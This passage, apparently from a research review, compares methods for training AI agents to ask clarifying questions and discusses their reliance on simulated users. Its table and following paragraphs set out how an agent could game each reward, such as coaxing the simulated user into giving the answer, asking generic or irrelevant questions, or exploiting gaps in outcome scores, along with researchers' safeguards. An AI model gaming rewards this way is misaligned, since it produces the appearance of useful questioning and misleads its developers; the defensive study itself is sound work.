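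Imitation worked much better here than in the CIGAsk study, where the fine-tuned model never asked. One likely reason is that the agent could see a list of possible items, and the list had only one item when the request was clear, which made it easy to learn when to ask. The ideal questioner also provided the right action for every step, which developers seldom have for ordinary work.

In more than 99% of its decisions, BACE followed the rule of asking whenever more than one item was still possible. This rule can produce questions that don't matter to the customer. If someone asks what size "that jacket" is and both possible jackets are XL, the reply is the same either way, but the scoring still requires the agent to identify the jacket.

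### How an agent could game each reward

An agent can learn to earn a reward without asking useful questions. The table shows what each method rewards, what the training needs and how an agent might exploit the reward.

| Method | What it rewards | What training needs | Possible exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARITI | Answerable questions about important kinds of information | Full reports and a model to judge the questions | Ask about the top-ranked kind whether or not the task needs it |
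| CIGAsk | Replies that make the correct answer likelier, and asking when a request is ambiguous | Correct answers and ambiguity labels | Get the user to reveal the answer |
| InfoPO | Replies that change the next action, and good outcomes | Scored outcomes | Ask broad questions that bring long replies |
| CLEAT | Better outcomes than by proceeding | Many runs from the same point | Take advantage of anything the outcome score omits |
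| Counterfactual replay | Better outcomes than an alternative action | Tools that can return to an earlier state | Take advantage of anything the outcome score omits |
| BACE | Right answers with few questions | Right answers and a cost per question | Ask when the answer makes no difference to the user |

Several of the researchers anticipated these problems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that a model could score well on answerability by turning facts in the report into questions. If a report says the build fails with exit code 1, for example, the model could ask what the exit code is. CLARITI's reward therefore checks for redundant questions first. It then checks for generic questions, because a model could otherwise ask for version numbers every time.

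Li and colleagues told their simulated user that it did not know the answer and must never give any figures. Without these instructions, CIGAsk could have earned its reward by asking the user for the answer. The model sometimes wrote both a question and the user's reply, or restated the request without asking anything. These failures were about twice as common without the ambiguity bonus.

Kong and colleagues checked whether InfoPO was encouraging vague questions. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% were targeted questions and 12% were generic ones. InfoPO gives this reward less weight as outcomes become more informative. When the researchers removed that adjustment, generic questions became much more common and conversations grew longer.

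Rewarding the outcome avoids many of these exploits, because a pointless question doesn't improve the result. But CLEAT would still assign no value to asking about the backup if the score didn't depend on whether the records could be restored.

### Dependence on simulated users

For all the methods in which an agent asks a user questions, the answers came from a program that knew what the user wanted. In the CLARITI study, GPT-5 answered from the full report. In BACE, a script always gave the exact answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that CLEAT works with real people, and the other studies did not test their methods with real people either.

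A simulated user that answers poorly can make the training less effective. Li and colleagues repeated their training with two small models in place of GPT-4o as the simulated user. With the 7-billion-parameter model, CIGAsk scored 0.783, almost as high as before. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.677 and asked questions on only 46% of ambiguous requests. The smaller model's reply matched what the user meant in only one of eight manually checked cases. For instance, when the user meant a change from the first to the second quarter, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019". Useful questions therefore received little reward, and the agent learned to ask fewer of them.

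InfoPO did slightly better with a stronger simulated user than with the one used in training, so it had learned more than the first user's habits. But both users were cooperative language models, and training only on accurate replies would not teach an agent that "I think so" leaves open whether the backup works. Developers could add simulated users who are mistaken, vague or unavailable, and score whether the agent then tests the backup or chooses to archive.

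### Training an agent to state a ranked list

None of these studies trains an agent to state a ranked list of its assumptions. CLEAT comes closest, because its predictor scores every question on the menu. But the agent asks only the highest-scoring one, and the user never sees the ranking. CLARITI presents several questions together without telling the user which matter most.

CLEAT's comparisons could provide training data for such a list. For each assumption behind a plan, a developer could compare the outcome when the agent learns the truth with the outcome when it proceeds without knowing it. The reward could then be the value of the listed assumptions, minus a penalty for each one. The agent would still have to put the ranking into words, and the experiments on training accurate self-reports suggest that models can learn to describe some of what influences their choices.
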